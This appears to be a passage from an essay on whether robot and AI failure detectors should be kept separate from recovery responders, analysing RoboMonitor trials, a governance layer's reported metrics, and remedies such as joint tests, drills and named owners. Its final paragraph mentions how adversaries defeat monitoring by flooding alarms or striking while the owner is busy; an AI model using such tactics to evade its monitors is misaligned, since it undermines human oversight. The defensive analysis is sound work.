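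The control literature supports designing detection and response together, which does not require merging them. Lan and Patton (2022), in *An iterative strategy for robust integration of fault estimation and fault-tolerant control*, combine the separation principle with the small-gain theorem, which generalizes the rule that the product around a loop must stay below 1. Their design still has an estimator and a controller, and engineers could still inspect each one. The rule suggests a safe way to divide the work. One team could promise to keep $\kappa/\alpha$ below 1.8 and the other to keep $\delta/\lambda$ below 0.5. The product would then stay below 0.9, and each team could test its own part.

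### Separate components, tested as a pair

Few AI systems have equations good enough for that approach, but engineers can keep the parts separate and measure how they perform together. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) did this with a detector that monitors a robot through cameras. The detector receives only the images and the task instruction, so it can work with different controllers. About five times a second, it estimates which stage the task has reached, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. Separate software then starts one of several predefined recovery behaviours.

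The researchers ran 40 trials on a real two-armed robot that packs reels, and 40 in a simulation in which a robot sorts tools:

| | Real robot | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 18 | 12 |
| Detected | 15 | 11 |
| Detected and recovered | 13 | 11 |
| Handled from start to finish | 72% | 92% |
| Recoveries started by a false alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 35 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

The 72% is more useful than either part's score because it measures what the owner cares about, which is how often the robot recovers from a failure. On the real robot, three failures went undetected and two recoveries didn't work. A perfect detector with the same recovery rate would raise the expected number of successful recoveries from 13 to about 15.6, and perfect recovery with the same detector would raise it to 15, so neither part is clearly the bottleneck.

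The samples are small, and recovering from 13 of 18 failures is consistent with a true recovery rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The real robot had no false alarms in at least 22 trials without a failure, but with 22 trials the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%. For the robots in RESCUE, a few per cent was already too high because each alarm meant stopping and starting again. Ajith and colleagues also ran no comparison without the monitor, so some of the 13 recovered failures might have resolved without it.

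The result applies only to this detector and recovery software on this task, so replacing either part means repeating the test. *Towards Agentic Robots* points out that recovery is limited to the actions a system provides, and that a failed attempt often leaves objects out of place. The recovery software could therefore be unable to handle a new kind of failure even if the detector recognised it.

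### What separate scores can hide

The governance layer in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* also has a separate detector and responder, and its results look strong. It detected 61.3% of violations that occurred while an action was running, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. When each of the robot's skills contained its own safety checks instead, the figures were 35.1% and 58.0%. Removing the recovery manager from the full design cut the recovery success rate from 93.0% to 31.1%.

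Multiplying the layer's 61.3% detection rate by its 90.7% recovery rate gives about 56%, but this isn't the share of problems the layer handles. When the researchers set the watcher's sensitivity to zero, it detected nothing, yet the recovery rate stayed at about 90%. The experiment must have started recoveries without waiting for the watcher's alarm, so we can't tell from the two rates how often an alarm led to a successful recovery. The same calculation is valid for RoboMonitor because its recovery rate counts only the failures it had detected.

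The detection score also mostly reflects a setting the researchers chose. In the simulation, the watcher noticed each violation with a preset probability, which averaged 60% across the four environments. The result of 61.3% confirms that the program ran as intended, but it is little evidence of how well a real watcher would detect violations. The comparison with built-in safety checks is therefore much weaker evidence for separation than it appears from the gap in scores. A fairer test would run both designs on a physical robot, with the same sensors and failures, and count the problems each handled from start to finish.

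*Harnessing Embodied Agents* accepts that separate governance is sometimes the wrong choice. It may be too slow for control loops that run in under a millisecond. It is also hard to apply to a model that turns camera images directly into continuous movement, because there are no distinct actions to approve. A robot that does one task in a well-understood environment may benefit too little to justify the added complexity.

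### Disagreements about evidence and about power

Experiments could settle some of the dispute over whether to separate or join detection and response. Engineers can measure whether two detectors miss the same hazards, how much a responder disturbs the detector's readings, and whether trained officers reject false alarms more often than true ones. Someone who wants human approval only because they think humans are more accurate should give up that view if the measurements show that humans are not.

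Some people would keep a human in charge of a nuclear launch even if software made fewer mistakes, because they want an accountable person to make that choice. More data about error rates won't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should hold power.

The governance layer raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Its designers suggest that safety experts could write the rules, or that a company could derive them from official standards and refine them using past records. They see it as an advantage that an organisation can change the rules without rewriting the agent, but this also moves power from the agent's developer to whoever edits the rules. In the simulation, the watcher responded to people coming too close only in the environment designated as shared with humans, and it caught just 24.8% of such cases overall. An experiment could estimate how many injuries a different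 setting would prevent, but people would still have to decide whether the manufacturer, the employer or the workers near the robot should control the setting.

Many disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, if the governance layer crashes, the robot can either stop or continue unmonitored, and the current design stops it. How much damage each choice is likely to cause is a factual question. But stopping mainly harms the owner's interests, while continuing mainly endangers people nearby, so the choice also depends on whose losses matter more and who gets to decide.

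### What each remedy fixes and what it leaves

Teams that keep detection and response separate have four practical remedies, and each works on different interface failures:

| Remedy | Failures it addresses | Failures it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written contract | The parts assume different things, or their delays add up to too much | Assumptions that nobody noticed |
| Joint test | The response costs more than it saves, or the alarm says too little | Situations missing from the test, including overload |
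| Full drill | Nobody answers, orders conflict, or the responder is overloaded | Gradual loss of trust after many false alarms |
| Named owner | Everyone leaves the alarm to someone else | An owner who is overloaded or lacks the power to act |

A contract takes the least effort of these options, and it can include numbers, such as a maximum delay or each team's share of the limit on a feedback loop. Someone still has to check those numbers whenever detection or response changes.

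Joint tests need more runs than teams may expect. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms affect fewer than 2% of sound runs, a team needs about 150 sound runs with no false alarms. Collecting these runs is easy in simulation but slow on a real robot. The team also has to compare results with and without the intervention to learn how many sound runs the intervention ruins.

A full drill adds the people, phones and workload that a joint test leaves out. For example, calling Waymo's emergency hotline many times at once could have revealed the long waits before the blackout. But staff who know about a drill may be unusually alert, and an afternoon's exercise can't reproduce months of needless alarms. It also can't show how an officer would respond to a warning of nuclear attack that might be real.

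Naming an owner helps only if that person has the power to act, as the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment did. An owner also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and a limit on how many alarms can arrive at once.

An adversary can get around all four, for example by deliberately setting off alarms or waiting until the named owner is busy. Teams can invite skilled outsiders to attack the pair in a drill, which should reveal some weaknesses. They need to repeat the drill as attackers learn.
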